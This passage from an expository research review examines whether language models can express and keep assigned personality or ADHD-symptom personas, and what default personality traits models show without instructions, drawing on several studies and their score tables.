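Jiang and colleagues compared word use instead. In 2,467 essays by people, they found 135 links between the five traits and kinds of words, such as more words about worry in essays by neurotic writers. Of these links, 66 also appeared in GPT-4's stories and 42 in GPT-3.5's. The models' stories also had links that the essays lacked, such as more words about achievement from conscientious characters. The essays and the stories came from different prompts, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, the results suggest that GPT-4 portrays traits partly accurately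 and partly as stereotypes.

Human readers can recover assigned traits too. In the same study, people judged 32 of GPT-4's stories that didn't name any traits and were right up to 80 percent of the time, depending on the trait. They did worse when they knew that an AI had written the stories. In *PsychAdapter*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the models instead of the prompt, and expert raters found that the text matched the intended Big Five traits with 87.3 percent accuracy.

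So people can recognize the traits in the text, as other models can. But models learned their stereotypes from people's writing, and readers may hold the same ones. Agreement between a model and its readers shows that the text conveys the trait, but not that people with the trait write that way.

### How well an assigned persona lasts

A stereotyped character can still be stable. *Stable Personas* tested stability over time using symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) instead of personality traits. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, played a person with high, moderate or low symptoms, or received no persona. In the first experiment, each model described a typical workday and filled in an ADHD questionnaire 50 times for each version of each persona. Three models then rated the descriptions without being told which persona was behind them.

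| Persona | Self-report (0 to 36) | Observer rating (0 to 36) |
|---|---|---|
| High symptoms | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| Low symptoms | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| None assigned | 14.7 | 2.2 |

The assigned persona accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in the observer ratings, and differences between runs under the same conditions accounted for only 7 percent. The first figure is high partly because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones. But the small variation between runs shows that a model can play the same character again in a new conversation.

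The models' ratings also seem sound for these descriptions. Five psychologists rated 20 of them, and their average ratings agreed very closely with the models' (.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In the second experiment, self-reports stayed steady over 18 turns with a neutral partner, but the observer rating of the high-symptom persona fell from 17.5 after six turns to 15.3 after 12 and 14.0 after 18. GPT-5.1's rating fell by 5.5 points and Claude's by 1.6.

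The real decline may be steeper, because the observers rated the whole conversation up to each point. If each rating was a simple average over the turns, the last six turns would score about 11.4 (3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3).

However, the persona may not have faded. The conversation may have moved away from topics that would reveal symptoms, or the raters may judge long texts differently. The raters also agreed with each other less as the conversations went on. The steady self-reports don't show whether the persona faded, because the model could still read its instructions when it filled in the questionnaire.

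Reusens and colleagues tested whether personas stay stable across tasks. They gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics, then had them answer surveys, write essays and social media posts, and hold short chats. GPT-4o judged which traits each text showed, except for the survey answers.

The researchers measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 if every text gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly split. With two possible labels, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.47. For Llama 3.3 70B, average entropy was 0.07 for happy and sad personas, 0.23 for occupations, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. Models were particularly poor at staying antagonistic or careless, perhaps because their training favours agreeable and careful answers.

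In the chats, the models were not significantly more consistent on traits the researchers had assigned than on traits they hadn't. This failure is less serious than it sounds because the measure counts a neutral answer as inconsistent, and a persona with strong political views, for example, has little reason to mention them when asked about music.

Assigning one trait also changed others. Sad personas came across as more introverted and less conscientious than happy ones, and economist personas came across as more introverted than those with other occupations. A scorer may therefore detect traits that nobody assigned, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular score comes from the instruction.

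The tests so far also mostly examine text. Wigler and colleagues discuss earlier research in which an assigned persona changed a model's questionnaire answers more than its behaviour. They suspect the one-sentence personas in that research had too little detail. Their own study can't confirm this, because its models told life stories and never had to make a decision in character.

### Models without an assigned persona

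These experiments show that a model can express a personality and largely keep to it while the instructions are in its prompt. We learn little from them about whether the model has a persona by default. To find that out, researchers have to leave out the instructions.

Several of the studies also tested models without a persona as a control. In *Stable Personas*, these models reported moderate ADHD symptoms (14.7) but showed almost none in their writing (2.2). The self-reported score may mean very little, since a model that chose one of the two middle answers to every question would score between 12 and 24. Reusens and colleagues found that models tended to come across as happy, agreeable, conscientious and open unless the persona suggested otherwise.

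Wigler and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They had models answer the questionnaire and tell a life story without giving them a personality description, and Claude Sonnet scored the stories. The table compares two of the models with the average person on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | People | Gemini 3 Flash, questionnaire | Gemini 3 Flash, story | Grok 4.1 Fast, questionnaire | Grok 4.1 Fast, story |
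|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Emotionality | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Extraversion | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Openness | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Both models stayed on the same side of the human average on all six traits in both tasks. Their stories also received similar scores across five repetitions of the task, with a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points. This is some evidence for a default persona that carries over between tasks.

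However, the persona isn't distinctive. The two models come from different companies, but their scores never differ by more than 0.6 points on the same task. Their emotionality scores change by 1.2 to 1.5 points between tasks, so the task matters more than the model for this trait. The scoring method may account for some of that change, because the models rated themselves on the questionnaire and Claude rated the stories.

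*A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* argues that models have no stable inner dispositions, only regularities in their output that depend on training and context. Even if that is right, a regularity that persists across tasks would still count as a stable persona in the sense used here.

Measuring a model's internal activity could help, since it doesn't depend on a text classifier. Researchers could score conversations like the emotional one in *The Assistant Axis* turn by turn and check whether personality scores change as internal activity drifts from the Assistant's usual pattern. A close match would suggest that the scores follow the model's default persona and not just the topic.

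The assign-and-recover design could also help explain the 2024 results. Researchers could tell Llama 2 to write as an INFP and then as an ESTJ, have it produce posts and comments in each role, and run Song and colleagues' classifier on all four sets. If the posts were labeled ESTJ and the comments INFP in both roles, the labels would reflect the writing task or the model's failure to follow the instruction. If the labels matched the assigned role in both tasks, the classifier would have recovered a known personality, a test that could not be run on the celebrities.
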